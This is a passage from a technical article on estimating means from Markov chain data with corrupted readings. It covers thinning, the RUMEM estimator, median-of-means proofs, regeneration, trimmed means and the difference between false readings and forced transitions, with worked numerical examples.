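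This result describes the worst chains, and some problems avoid part of the loss. If the errors in the regression are independent of the state, Bresler and colleagues show that their contribution falls to σ²d/N, up to logarithmic factors, with no dependence on τ_mix. Variance inflation likewise did not affect the server's measurement noise. But the chain still has to visit the states that matter. Bresler and colleagues show that a run of a two-state chain much like the machine can miss one state altogether, and then no algorithm can learn anything about that state. For a Gaussian autoregression with independent noise, they found an algorithm whose noise error grows only with √τ_mix.

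Even for the worst chains, the loss need not be much more than a factor of τ_mix. In the regression problem, Bresler and colleagues match their lower bound up to logarithmic factors with an algorithm that keeps roughly one observation per mixing time and discards the rest.

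## Can the data be thinned until they are almost independent?

A simple way to deal with correlated readings is to keep only every g-th one, where g is called the thinning gap. The influence of a Markov chain's current state on its later states fades over time, so readings far enough apart are almost independent, and methods for independent data should work on them.

Thinning also eases the conflict between correlation and corruption. For the machine that is jammed a tenth of the time, a block average needs about 28,700 consecutive readings to be reliable. If 0.1% of the readings are false, such a block contains about 29 false readings, and almost no block is clean. A block of 144 independent draws would be just as reliable. If its readings come from widely separated minutes, it has a 13% chance of containing a false one.

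### The estimator

Maity and Mitra turned this idea into an estimator called RUMEM (Robust Univariate Mean Estimator for Markovian Data), a component of their reinforcement learning algorithm Robust-TD. The chain is stationary with finitely many states, and Huber contamination affects only the readings. As before, F(x) is the mean clean reading in state x, and μ is the mean of F under π. The theorem also assumes that |F(x)| is at most ψ and that the noise variance is at most ρ². The false values are arbitrary and may depend on the state and the time.

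RUMEM has three steps:

1. Keep readings 1, g+1, 2g+1 and so on. This leaves n readings, which is N/g rounded up.
2. Split them in order into K blocks of equal length B.
3. Average each block and report the median of the averages.

The statistician must supply the mixing time τ_mix, the corruption fraction ε and the failure probability δ. The parameters are then

g = τ_mix log₂(6N/δ), ε′ = ε + (32/(3n)) log(24/δ), K = 12ε′n + (256/7) log(N/δ),

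with g and K rounded up. If N is at least 4Kg, then with probability at least 1−δ,

|μ̂ − μ| ≤ C max{ψ, ρ} · (√ε + √((g/N) log(N/δ))),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. The second term is the error one would expect from N/g independent samples, apart from the N inside the logarithm. The first term is the usual corruption bias for finite variance, and g does not appear in it, because thinning removes true and false readings in the same proportion.

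### Replacing the path by independent draws

The proof uses a coupling lemma that Bresler and colleagues proved for regression. Dorfman and Levy (2022) used it for optimization in *Adapting to Mixing Time in Stochastic Optimization with Markovian Data*, and Maity and Mitra adapted their argument. Let d_mix(g) be the chain's distance from π after g steps from the worst starting state. By this lemma, one can construct the n retained states together with n independent draws from π so that the two lists differ with probability at most (n−1)·d_mix(g).

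The machine draws a fresh state with probability 0.01 at each step. If it does so at least once in every gap between retained readings, the retained states are exactly independent. A gap of g steps has no fresh draw with probability 0.99^g, so the chance that at least one of the n−1 gaps has none is at most (n−1) × 0.99^g.

For a general chain, the proof replaces one state at a time. Whatever the first retained state is, the distribution of the next one is within d_mix(g) of π. By the Markov property, all later states depend on the first only through that next one. Replacing the first state with an independent draw therefore changes the distribution of the whole list by at most d_mix(g). Repeating this for the second state, the third and so on changes it by at most (n−1)·d_mix(g) in total. Total variation distance is the smallest possible probability of a mismatch, so the retained states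 and a list of independent draws can be constructed together so that they differ with at most this probability.

The argument averages the distance over starting states drawn from π, then bounds this average by the worst case, d_mix(g). Without the second step, the lemma holds with the mixing coefficient β(g) in place of d_mix(g). This version also covers processes without a finite mixing time, such as the autoregression with normal noise.

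The distance d_mix at least halves with every mixing time, so a gap of log₂(6N/δ) mixing times makes the coupling fail with probability at most δ/6. (The halving rule applies to whole numbers of mixing times. Rounding can cost a factor of 2, but the proof also uses N where n would do, which more than makes up for it.)

The lemma applies to any estimator, so any guarantee for independent data also holds for the thinned path, with (n−1)·d_mix(g) added to its failure probability. In their 2026 paper on Q-learning, Maity and Mitra use a trimmed mean and assume independent states for simplicity, noting that blocking arguments extend the analysis to a single path.

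### The rest of the proof

Once the states are independent, the proof resembles the standard one for the median of means, with an allowance for corruption.

1. Each retained reading is false with probability ε, independently of the others. Bernstein's inequality shows that more than 3ε′n/2 of them are false with probability at most δ/12. The extra term in ε′ covers cases where the expected number εn is so small that chance could easily double it.
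2. A clean reading has mean μ and variance at most ψ² + ρ², which is at most 2 max{ψ, ρ}². Call this last quantity s². By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a clean block exceeds μ by more than 2s/√B with probability at most 1/4. The condition N ≥ 4Kg ensures that B is at least N/(4Kg), so 2s/√B is at most r = 4s√(Kg/N).
3. If the median exceeds μ + r, at least half of the block averages do. At most 3ε′n/2 blocks contain a false reading, and K is large enough for this to be at most K/8. So at least 3K/8 clean blocks must be too high, although only a quarter of clean blocks should be. Hoeffding's inequality makes this unlikely.
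4. Overestimates have three sources of failure: the coupling, the number of false readings, and the clean blocks. Each has probability at most δ/6. The same holds for underestimates, so the total is at most δ.

In step 3, the number of clean blocks is random, but Hoeffding's inequality needs a fixed number. Maity and Mitra therefore apply the inequality separately to every possible number from 7K/8 to K and add up the resulting bounds. The sum has about K/8 terms, each at most e^(−7K/256), and the formula for K includes log(N/δ) to compensate for the factor K/8.

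This sum is unnecessary. Under Huber contamination, the coin flips that decide which readings are false are independent of the clean values. Hoeffding's inequality therefore bounds the probability by e^(−7K/256) for each possible set of clean blocks, and the same bound holds after averaging over these sets. As a result, log(6/δ) can replace log(N/δ) in K. The method of de Juan and Mazuelas avoids the random number by ranking the block averages as they stood before the attack. It also needs no assumption about how the adversary chose which retained readings to corrupt, as long as the adversary did not corrupt too many.

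### The theorem with numbers

Take the machine's mixing time of 128 steps, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01.

| | N = 10⁷ | N = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Thinning gap g | 4,158 | 4,583 |
| Retained readings n | 2,406 | 21,820 |
| Expected false readings among them | 2.4 | 22 |
| False readings the proof allows for | 128 | 157 |
| Blocks K | 1,784 | 2,101 |
| Readings per block | 1 | 10 |
| Sample size required, 4Kg | 29.7 million | 38.5 million |
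| Error bound from the proof | none | 1.76 max{ψ, ρ} |

The theorem does not apply with ten million readings, because its sample-size condition first holds at about 33 million. With ten million, there are so many blocks that each holds a single reading, so the estimator is the median of the thinned data, which is 0 for the machine.

With a hundred million readings the theorem applies, but its error bound of 1.76 max{ψ, ρ} is useless. The true mean lies between −ψ and ψ, so answering 0 without looking at the data gives an error of at most ψ. The constant C from the proof makes the bound about 27 times larger than the rest of the formula, which gives 0.064 max{ψ, ρ}. The bound falls below max{ψ, ρ} only at about 480 million readings, and with unlimited data it levels off at 0.62 max{ψ, ρ}.

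The constants also limit how much corruption the theorem allows. Since K is at least 12εn, the condition N ≥ 4Kg can hold only if ε is at most 1/48, or about 2%. When ε is above 0.26%, the explicit bound exceeds max{ψ, ρ} at every sample size. For independent data, de Juan and Mazuelas allow 40% corruption.

Actual corruption accounts for 262 of the 2,101 blocks. Another 996 come from the safety margin in ε′, and 842 from log(N/δ). With ε = 0, the formula would still give about 1,840 blocks, whereas the standard proof for clean independent data needs 37 at this δ.

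Having too many blocks affects the estimate as well as the bound. For the machine, each block average comes from ten nearly independent readings, so it is a multiple of 0.1. About 35% of the averages are 0 and 39% are 0.1, so the median is 0.1, which happens to equal the true mean. If the machine were jammed 6% of the time, about 54% of the blocks would contain no jam, and RUMEM would almost certainly estimate the mean as 0, meaning that the machine never jams.

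Better tuning removes much of the problem. The bound that de Juan and Mazuelas derived from quantiles also applies to the thinned data, once the coupling has made them independent. With probability above 99.7%, at most 40 of the 21,820 retained readings are false. With 240 blocks of 90 readings, the error is then at most 0.22σ with probability at least 99%. For the machine, σ is 0.3, so the error bound is 0.067 instead of 1.76. With ten million readings, where the theorem gives no bound, the same gap of 4,158 and 85 blocks of 28 guarantee an error of at most 0.42σ.

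Part of this improvement comes from using σ, the standard deviation of a reading. Maity and Mitra instead bound the variance by ψ² + ρ², which changes when a constant is added to every reading. The server's mean response times are 20 and 100 milliseconds, so ψ is 100, although σ is 36. Subtracting 60 from every reading would reduce ψ to 40 without changing the problem.

### A shorter gap

The logarithms also weaken the bound. Since g contains log₂(6N/δ), the chance term in the theorem is of order √(τ_mix log₂(6N/δ) log(N/δ)/N). The lower bound of Sarkar and colleagues for clean data from the worst chains has only log(1/δ) in place of the two logarithms. For N = 10⁸ and δ = 0.01, the product of the two logarithms is about 824, while log(1/δ) is about 4.6, so the chance term is about 13 times larger than it would be with log(1/δ) alone.

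Some of this comes from the coupling proof counting the whole run as a failure if even one of the 21,820 retained states differs from its independent counterpart. The median of means can tolerate a few wrong readings.

One can instead build the coupling one reading at a time. Each retained state then differs from its independent counterpart with probability at most d_mix(g), whatever happened before, and the mismatched readings can count as extra corruption. Maity and Mitra do not take this step, but it follows from the same argument. The gap g then only has to be large enough that d_mix(g) is small compared with ε, so it grows with log(1/ε) rather than log(N/δ).

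A gap of 12 mixing times, for example, adds at most 2⁻¹², or 0.024%, to the corruption fraction. For the machine, this gap is 1,536 steps, so keeping one reading per gap leaves 6,511 of the ten million. With 140 blocks of 46 readings each, the error is at most 0.32σ with probability at least 99%, compared with 0.42σ for the longer gap.

### The precision that thinning costs

People who run Markov chain simulations often thin the output, keeping every g-th value to save storage or reduce correlation. Thinning rarely improves an average. *Analyzing MCMC Output* (2019), a review, reports that a thinned average always has a larger variance than the average of the full run. Owen (2015), in *Statistically efficient thinning of a Markov chain sampler*, studies the main exception, in which computing the quantity of interest takes a long time compared with advancing the chain. Skipping most of these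 computations then leaves time for a longer run. This does not help a statistician who already has a fixed set of data.

If correlations shrink by a factor of λ at each step, Owen's formula for readings that cost nothing extra gives the fraction of the effective sample size that remains after thinning:

(1/g) · (1+λ)/(1−λ) · (1−λ^g)/(1+λ^g).

The table applies it to 10⁸ clean readings of the machine, for which λ = 0.99. The last column gives the lemma's bound on the probability that the coupling fails.

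| Gap g | Readings kept | Effective sample size kept | Coupling failure, (n−1)·d_mix(g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000,000 | 99.9% | above 1 |
| 128 | 781,250 | 88% | above 1 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 20% | above 1 |
| 1,720 | 58,140 | 12% | 0.0016 |
| 4,583 | 21,820 | 4% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Keeping one reading per mixing time loses little information, because neighboring readings mostly repeat one another. The heavy losses come from the longer gaps that the proof requires. At a gap of 1,000, neighboring retained readings have a correlation of only 0.00004, but the lemma still gives no guarantee, because it requires all 100,000 of them to match independent draws at once. The theorem's gap is longer than necessary, because the dependence between the machine's readings decays faster than the halving rule assumes and because the formula for g uses N where n would suffice. This gap reduces the coupling's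 failure probability to 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, when δ/6 = 0.0017 would have been enough.

Thinning can even raise the correlation between consecutive readings. For the ±1 chain that flips with probability 0.9, 10,000 readings estimate the mean as accurately as 90,000 independent ones. If only every second reading is kept, each tends to have the same sign as the one before it, so the remaining 5,000 are only as accurate as about 1,100 independent readings.

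Lovas and Tukora avoid discarding data by averaging consecutive readings, which requires a different proof.

### An adversary who knows the grid

The theorem assumes Huber contamination, and thinning depends on that assumption more than the median of means does. If each reading is corrupted independently with probability ε, thinning leaves the corrupted share at about ε. An adversary who chooses which readings to corrupt may replace εN of them, but the estimator uses only about N/g readings. If the adversary knows which readings will be kept and corrupts as many of those as it can, their corrupted share rises to gε, or to 100% if gε is above 1.

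In the example with N = 10⁸, the adversary may replace 100,000 readings, and RUMEM keeps only 21,820, so the adversary can falsify every one of them. It can control the median by replacing just one reading in each of 1,051 blocks, about 0.001% of the data. The corrupted share of the retained readings would stay within 0.1% only if the adversary could replace no more than about 22 of the 10⁸ readings.

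An adversary who knows the grid can carry out this attack without seeing the data, by writing enormous values at positions 1, 4,584, 9,167 and so on. With independent data, choosing positions without seeing the values is normally no better than choosing them at random, but thinning makes only some positions matter.

Accidental patterns in the data can have the same effect. Suppose the machine's sensor gives one false reading every 60 minutes, so that about 1.7% of the readings are corrupted. If the statistician rounds the gap up to 4,620 minutes, which is exactly 77 hours, either all the retained readings are false or none are. A gap of 4,583 minutes shares no factor with 60, so about 1.7% of the retained readings are false, as in the full data.

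### Hiding the positions

One defense is to start the grid at a random position among the first g readings and keep that position secret until the attack is over. The g possible starting positions divide the data into g thinned paths. Whichever ε fraction of the readings the adversary corrupts, the average corrupted share across these paths is ε.

However, the failure probability can be large even when the corrupted share of a path averages ε. The adversary can concentrate on a few paths and hope the statistician picks one. Controlling the median on one path takes 1,051 false readings, so a budget of 100,000 covers 95 of the 4,583 paths. The statistician picks one of those with probability 2.1%, which is more than the intended δ of 1%. In general this probability is about 2εB, where B is the number of retained readings in a block. Longer blocks give more precise averages but make the attack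 more likely to succeed. With the better-tuned blocks of 90, the attack succeeds 18% of the time.

A different estimator on the chosen path does not help. Whenever gε is at least 1, the adversary can falsify every reading on up to about a fraction ε of the paths, and no estimator can recover the mean from such a path. A single random offset therefore cannot achieve a failure probability δ much below ε in this case, however much data there are. It may be adequate for δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, but not for the δ of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹ that learning algorithms need.

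Random subsampling has a more general theory for independent data. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) introduced the idea, defining a filter that runs an algorithm on a uniformly random part of a larger sample. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved that, with this filter, an adversary who sees the full sample has almost the same effect as one who must fix its corruption in advance by altering the distribution from which the data come. Their result holds for every algorithm and every type of corruption they consider.

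This generality requires a very large sample. If the algorithm uses n observations and its success probability may change by at most η, the full sample in Blanc and Valiant's theorem is of order n⁴/η⁴, times a squared logarithm. For n = 100 and η = 0.01, that is 10¹⁶ before the logarithm. They also proved that certain tasks require some polynomial increase in sample size.

The median of means needs much less, because its proof uses only the number of false readings in the subsample. But a uniformly random subsample of a Markov path would contain some readings that are close together and therefore correlated. A compromise is to divide the path into stretches of length 2g and independently pick one reading at random from the first half of each. Any two chosen readings are then more than g steps apart, so the coupling lemma still applies.

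The adversary can no longer rely on a single guess. If it replaces c readings in the first half of a stretch, the statistician picks one of them with probability c/g. The expected number of false readings retained is therefore at most εN/g, or about 22 in the example, however the adversary places them. Because the choices in different stretches are independent, the number retained is very unlikely to be far above its expected value, and in the example it exceeds 60 with probability below 10⁻⁹. The method therefore works for small δ, provided the adversary cannot learn the chosen positions before it acts. Its drawbacks are that the corrupted share of the retained readings can reach 2ε and that the estimator uses only one reading in every 9,166.

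## Can all the data be kept?

Thinning with the theorem's gap keeps only 2,406 of the machine's ten million readings. The alternative is to keep every reading, form the blocks from consecutive readings as usual, and change only the proof. This works because blocks long enough to give accurate averages are almost independent of each other.

### Odd blocks and even blocks

Lerasle and Oliveira (2011), in *Robust empirical mean estimators*, base a proof on this idea. They cut the path into an even number of consecutive blocks of length B and report the median of all the block averages. The proof treats the odd-numbered and even-numbered blocks as two separate groups. Any two blocks in the same group have at least one block from the other group between them, which serves as the gap.

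Viennet's coupling lemma then lets us replace the blocks in each group, one by one, with independent copies. Each copy has the same distribution as the original block and differs from it with probability at most β(B), where β is the mixing coefficient that compares the chain's distribution with π. With V blocks in each group, all the copies match the originals except with probability at most 2Vβ(B). If the overall median misses μ by t or more, so do at least half of all the block averages, and therefore at least half of those in one of the two groups. The copies within a group are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies.

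The proof also needs a bound on the variance of a block average. For β-mixing data, Lerasle and Oliveira assume a finite fourth moment. A finite variance is enough under φ-mixing, a stricter condition that limits how much any past event can change the probability of a future one. On a finite state space, φ(k) is the distance d(k) from π after k steps from the worst starting state. Their upper bound on the variance inflation factor v is then four times the sum of these distances. For the machine, this bound is 360, and the true factor is 199.

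For a failure probability of 0.01, 43 blocks in each group suffice if each block is bad with probability at most 1/4. Dividing ten million readings of the machine into 86 blocks puts about 116,000 readings in each, and the error is at most 2σ√(v/B), or 0.083σ. On the same clean data, thinning gives 0.25σ with the theorem's gap of 4,158 steps and 0.16σ with the shortest gap its coupling lemma permits, about 1,750 steps. With consecutive blocks, the chance that the coupling fails is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, so the dependence between blocks has almost no effect beyond requiring two groups.

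### Replacing Hoeffding's inequality

Coupling requires β(B) to be small, but some processes satisfy only the weaker α-mixing condition. Lovas and Tukora proved bounds for such processes in October 2026. They assume that the observations share one distribution with a finite moment of order 1+r for some r > 0, and that α(k) falls at least as fast as k^(−a) for some a > 0.

They first bound the probability that one block average misses μ by t or more. They truncate the observations at a power of B, use α(k) to limit the covariances of the truncated values, and use the finite moment to limit what the truncation removed. Markov's inequality then gives a probability of at most

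c/(t·B^b), where b = r/(2(1+r)) if a > 1,

and c depends on the moment and the mixing coefficients. For a < 1, b is smaller by a factor of a. When the variance is finite, b is 1/4, so halving the error requires blocks 16 times as long. Chebyshev's inequality requires only four times the length when v is finite. For a reversible chain with a spectral gap, it is therefore better to use Paulin's variance bound in this step, and the rest of the proof accepts any bound on a single block.

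The second step counts the bad blocks. Let p bound the probability that a block is bad, and let Δ = 1/2 − p. Lovas and Tukora replace Hoeffding's inequality with one by Rio for dependent variables. For any whole number q from 2 up to 2KΔ/7, the probability that at least half of the K blocks are bad is at most

4 exp( −(ΔK/(7q)) · log(1 + (2/7)ΔK/(K+q)) ) + (28/Δ)·α(qB).

The inequality in effect treats q neighboring blocks as one unit. A larger q puts more distance between units, which reduces the second term, but it also leaves fewer units, which weakens the exponential term.

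The best q depends on how fast α falls. For a fixed error size t and a fixed block length B, long enough that p is below 1/2, the failure probability falls at these rates as N grows:

| Dependence | Failure probability | Sample size needed for a small δ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | e^(−cN) | of order log(1/δ) |
| Geometric, α(k) of order ρ^k with ρ < 1 | κ^√N for some κ < 1 | of order log²(1/δ) |
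| Polynomial, α(k) of order k^(−a) with a > 1 | N^(−a) · log^a N | of order (1/δ)^(1/a), up to a logarithm |

With a = 2, for example, reducing δ by a factor of 100 takes about ten times as much data, whereas with independent data it takes only a fixed number of extra blocks.

However, the rate is still exponential for a Markov chain with a finite mixing time. Its successive blocks also form a Markov chain, and if they are at least τ_mix long, this chain has a mixing time of at most two blocks. Paulin's version of Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the share of bad blocks and, with p = 1/4, bounds the failure probability by 2e^(−K/144).

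The constants in these proofs differ a lot. The next table gives the number of blocks each proof requires to estimate the machine's mean to within 0.05. All use blocks of 28,700 readings, for which Chebyshev's inequality gives p = 1/4. The last row uses a simpler bound that Lovas and Tukora derive by applying Chebyshev's inequality to the number of bad blocks.

| How the proof counts bad blocks | Condition on the dependence | Blocks for δ = 0.01 | Blocks for δ = 10⁻⁶ |
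|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling, odd and even groups | Small β(B) | 86 | 234 |
| Paulin's inequality for the chain of blocks | Finite mixing time | 763 | 2,090 |
| Rio's inequality | Small α(qB) | about 4,900 | about 12,300 |
| Chebyshev's inequality | Summable α | about 690 | about 6.9 million |

Rio's inequality therefore requires about 140 million readings at δ = 0.01, compared with 2.5 million for coupling, but it also covers processes for which β does not fall. The autoregression driven by coin flips is not α-mixing, and for that case Lovas and Tukora point to work by Xu and colleagues that measures dependence differently.

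Corruption requires only a small change to the proof. If an adversary who has seen the whole sample alters at most n₀ of the K blocks, Lovas and Tukora count all of these as bad. The same inequality then holds with Δ = 1/2 − n₀/K − p, provided this is positive. For example, if a block is bad with probability p = 1/4 without corruption, the inequality still holds when the adversary alters just under a quarter of the blocks.

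Lovas and Tukora checked much of this in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. They checked the argument that counts bad blocks, the version with corruption, and a set of single-block bounds with explicit constants. They assumed Rio's inequality but fully verified the simpler bound from Chebyshev's inequality. They did not check the probabilistic part of the single-block bound c/(t·B^b), so they verified only the constants for the theorem that relies on it and for the rates N^(−a)·log^a N and κ^√N.

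### Cutting the path where the chain starts afresh

Blocks can also be made exactly independent by cutting the path each time the Markov chain returns to a chosen state. After each of these returns, called regenerations, the chain's future has the same distribution and does not depend on what came before. The resulting blocks, called cycles, have random lengths. For the machine, one can cut at each repair, so that a cycle consists of a working spell, which lasts 1,000 minutes on average, and a jam, which lasts 111 minutes on average.

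The stationary mean equals the mean total of the readings in a cycle divided by the mean cycle length, which here is 111/1,111, or about 0.1. The totals and the lengths have to be summed separately before dividing, because averaging the cycles' individual averages generally gives a different number.

Łatuszyński, Miasojedow and Niemiro (2009), in *Nonasymptotic bounds on the estimation error for regenerative MCMC algorithms*, analyze this method for Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), in which a computer simulates a chain in order to compute averages under π. Their estimator continues the simulation until the first regeneration after step n and then takes the ordinary average. Its mean squared error is at most

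(vσ²/n) · (1 + n₀/n),

where n₀ is now the mean squared cycle length divided by the mean cycle length, minus 1. For the machine n₀ is about 2,000, so with ten million readings the correction is 0.02%.

On a continuous state space, a chain may never return to exactly the same state. Łatuszyński and colleagues instead assume that whenever the chain is in a certain set of states, its next state has some fixed probability of being drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the current state. A step drawn this way is called a regeneration. Finding these steps in a recorded path requires the chain's transition probabilities, which someone running a simulation has but an observer of an unknown process usually lacks.

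Their analysis assumes clean data, but even rare corruption can affect most cycles. Suppose a reliable log records the machine's repairs, so the cycle boundaries are correct, but each reading is false with probability 0.001. Then 55% of the cycles contain at least one false reading, so a median over single cycles has no clean majority. Discarding the affected cycles, even if one could identify them, would bias the estimate, because long cycles are more likely to contain a false reading. In the clean cycles, working spells average only 500 minutes and jams 100, so the estimate would approach 100/600, or 0.167, instead of 0.1. Without the log, a single false zero during a jam would also look like a repair and split a cycle in two.

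### Several independent chains

Someone who can run the chain several times can take the median over separate runs, which makes the independence between blocks exact. Niemiro and Pokarowski (2009), in *Fixed precision MCMC estimation by median of products of averages*, worked out how to divide the effort. Each run should be just long enough for Chebyshev's inequality to limit its chance of missing by more than t to about 12%. An odd number of runs, at least 2.3 log(1/(2δ)), then brings the failure probability of the median down to δ. The total comes to about

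19.3 · (vσ²/t²) · log(1/(2δ))

readings, which is roughly ten times what a normal approximation would suggest when t and δ are small. Unlike that approximation, it comes with a guarantee at the actual sample size.

Estimating the machine's mean to within 0.05 at δ = 0.01 takes 11 runs of about 60,000 readings each, or 660,000 in all, if each run starts from π. The coupling argument of Lerasle and Oliveira gives the same guarantee for a single run cut into 22 blocks of this length, so one long run needs at most twice as many readings as separate runs do.

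This method needs a bound on the mean squared error of each run. Niemiro and Pokarowski proved one with leading term exactly vσ²/n for finite chains, including non-reversible ones. Łatuszyński, Miasojedow and Niemiro (2011), in *Nonasymptotic bounds on the estimation error of MCMC algorithms*, extended this to infinite state spaces and unbounded functions. In one of their examples, the true root mean squared error of a run of 10,000 steps is 1.03/√n. Their inequality gives 1.04/√n with the exact constants, but 2.75/√n with only constants that can be computed from the transition rule. Most of the looseness therefore comes from bounding the variance of the chain.

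Separate runs are especially useful when the corruption is confined to a few of them, for example because one of many sensors is broken. Leskelä and Dreveton (2026) study this case in *Robust estimation of a Markov chain transition matrix from multiple sample paths*. Rather than take a median, they estimate the transition matrix by pooling the transition counts from all the chains, some of which may be entirely false. If a share η of the chains is false, their error bound contains a term 4η/π_min, where π_min is the smallest long-run frequency of any state in the clean chains. Running the chains longer does not reduce this term.

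When the goal is a mean, false runs can only move the median over runs up or down the ranking of the clean run averages, which get closer together as the runs get longer. For runs of length n, the error is at most of order σ√(v/n) if the share of false runs is well below one half. But if false readings are scattered over all the runs, each run is just a long block, and almost every run will be corrupted.

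### Long blocks and scattered corruption

Dependence requires long blocks, but blocks must also be short enough that scattered corruption leaves most of them clean. If an adversary places the false readings, B must be below 1/(2ε), as with independent data. If the positions are random, some false readings land in the same block, and B can reach about 0.69/ε. With B below 1/(2ε), the standard deviation of a block average, about σ√(v/B), is at least σ√(2εv), however long the path is.

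This gives a bound on the estimate through the ranking argument of de Juan and Mazuelas. With unlimited data, the share of clean blocks in any range approaches its probability even though the blocks are dependent, so the only change from the independent case is that vσ² replaces σ². With the best block length, about 0.21/ε, the corruption bias is at most 3.4σ√(εv). This rate follows from the variance formula and the number of spoiled blocks, but it is not a published theorem. Under a finite variance, the single-block bound of Lovas and Tukora would guarantee only a bias of order ε^(1/4).

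Thinning avoids the factor v under Huber contamination. The table gives the bounds for unlimited data.

| Corruption fraction ε | Thinned, Huber contamination, any chain | Consecutive blocks, server (v = 3.8) | Consecutive blocks, machine (v = 199) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.03σ | 0.07σ | 0.48σ |
| 0.001 | 0.11σ | 0.21σ | above σ |
| 0.01 | 0.34σ | 0.66σ | above σ |

An error bound above σ is useless because the plain median of the readings is already within about σ of the mean. For the machine, the median of means itself also fails. At 0.1% corruption, a strong adversary can spoil half of the blocks unless each block has fewer than 500 readings, and with blocks that short, the median of means is 0 even without corruption.

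With less corruption or less data, consecutive blocks can be better. Suppose ten of the machine's ten million readings are false. With 160 blocks of 62,500, the error is at most 0.11σ with probability at least 99%, even if a strong adversary chose the ten readings. Thinning gives about 0.16σ, and only under Huber contamination. Up to constants, consecutive blocks have the smaller error as long as N is below g·log(1/δ)/(εv), where g is the thinning gap, or about 40 million readings in this example. Against a strong adversary who knows which readings are kept, thinning is worse at any sample size if g is larger than v, because the corrupted share of the kept readings can rise to gε.

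Regeneration gives the same rate as consecutive blocks. Let ℓ be the mean cycle length. If one false reading makes a whole cycle unusable, up to a fraction εℓ of the cycles are bad. Łatuszyński and colleagues show that the total deviation of the readings from μ over one cycle has variance ℓvσ². A good robust estimator for independent data then has an error of order √(εℓ) · σ√(ℓv) per cycle. Dividing by ℓ gives σ√(εv) again.

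### Avoiding the conflict

The factor v in the corruption bias comes from treating a whole stretch of readings as lost when one of them is false. The trimmed mean doesn't do this, because it clips each reading separately.

With unlimited data, the trimmed mean's guarantee against corruption does not require independence. As the path grows, the share of clean readings in any range approaches that range's stationary probability. The trimmed mean ignores the order of the readings within each half of the sample, so its corruption bias is the same as for independent data with the same distribution. At 1% corruption in each half, this bias is at most 0.20σ for any distribution with finite variance, even against a strong adversary. Therefore, no lower bound of order σ√(εv) can hold for all estimators.

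If the statistician clips 1% of the machine's readings at each end, the cutoffs are 0 and 1, because a tenth of the readings are ones. With 0.1% of the readings false, the trimmed mean then moves by at most 0.001, whereas the median of consecutive block averages is 0 instead of 0.1.

How much data the trimmed mean needs on a Markov path is a separate question. The bounds of Maity and Mitra, like those in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) and *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025), are for independent samples. Paulin's Bernstein inequality suggests what a theorem for one path might look like. The trimming fraction would have to be of order ε + τ_mix log(1/δ)/N, so that the cutoffs are reliable and no single long visit to a rare state dominates the average. The error would then be of order

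σ(√ε + √(τ_mix log(1/δ)/N)),

which matches the lower bounds for corruption and for dependence. A full proof would also have to deal with the dependence between the half of the path that sets the cutoffs and the half that supplies the average, perhaps by leaving a gap between them.

The median of means can also avoid the conflict if the blocks are interleaved. With K blocks, the first contains readings 1, K+1, 2K+1 and so on, the second contains readings 2, K+2, 2K+2 and so on, and the rest follow the same pattern. Every reading is used, and each false one still spoils only one block, even if the adversary knows the layout. Readings within a block are K steps apart, so they are almost independent when K is large.

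Ten million readings of the machine with 0.1% corruption can be split into 50,000 interleaved blocks of 200. The standard deviation of a block average is then 0.07σ, about a tenth of its value for 200 consecutive readings. The adversary can spoil at most 20% of the blocks, which limits the corruption bias to about 0.11σ. However, neighboring blocks contain almost the same clean readings and tend to go bad together, so 50,000 blocks provide far less protection against chance than 50,000 independent ones would. If every group of blocks within a few mixing times of each other counts as roughly one block, a few hundred effective blocks remain, which should be enough for moderate values of δ. Turning this estimate into a guarantee would require an inequality that bounds the number of bad interleaved blocks.

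## Does it matter whether corruption hits the readings or the chain itself?

In all the results so far, the chain ran undisturbed and only the recorded readings were false. An adversary could also falsify the record of the states or interfere with the process itself. Suppose the machine that is jammed a tenth of the time has a meter that measures lost output each minute, 0 when the machine works and 1 when it is jammed, and a log that records its state.

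A false reading, such as a meter value of 1,000,000, corrupts the data for a single minute. It doesn't affect the machine or any other reading.

A false state report is a log entry of "jammed" for a minute when the machine was working. The error doesn't affect the machine itself. Since the entry has to name a state that exists, it changes the recorded share of jammed minutes by at most 1/N. But it adds two false transitions to the log, a jam and a repair.

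In a forced transition, somebody actually jams the machine. The log and the meter then record the jam, which lasts until the next repair, 111 minutes later on average.

The table shows the long-run effect when a false report of a jam, or a forced jam, occurs with probability 0.001 in each minute.

| Attack | Share of minutes recorded as jammed | Apparent chance of a jam | Apparent chance of a repair |
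|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.0010 | 0.0090 |
| False reports of a jam | 0.101 | 0.0020 | 0.0178 |
| Forced jams | 0.182 | 0.0020 | 0.0090 |

False reports hardly change the share of jammed minutes, but they make the machine appear to jam and recover twice as often as it does. Computing the mixing time from this log would give 64 steps instead of 128.

Forced jams nearly double the actual share of jammed minutes. In the equivalent description of the machine, it draws a fresh state with probability 0.01 per minute, and its present state depends only on the latest fresh draw or forced jam. About one in eleven of these events is a forced jam, so the share is 1/11 + (10/11) × 0.1, or about 0.182. The adversary acted in only 0.1% of the minutes, but 8.2% of them differ from those of an undisturbed machine that makes the same fresh draws, so the corruption fraction understates the damage.

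No robust estimator can undo this, because none of the readings is false. The record looks exactly like one from an undisturbed machine that jams with probability 0.002. An estimator must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be off by at least 0.041 from either 0.1 or 0.182, no matter how long the run is. By contrast, the trimmed mean hardly moved when 0.1% of the readings were false.

### Outliers in time series

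Time series statisticians have long made a similar distinction. In 1972 Fox separated outliers that affect only the observation on which they occur from outliers that also affect later observations. Stockinger and Dutter, in *Robust Time Series Analysis*, describe the models that followed. An additive outlier is an error added to one observation without changing the underlying process. An innovation outlier is an unusually large shock to the process itself.

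Suppose each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise. An additive outlier of 100 changes one reading by 100. An innovation outlier of 100 raises successive readings by 100, 90, 81 and so on, for a total of 1,000. In a run of 10,000 readings, the additive outlier moves the sample mean by 0.01 and the innovation outlier moves it by 0.1.

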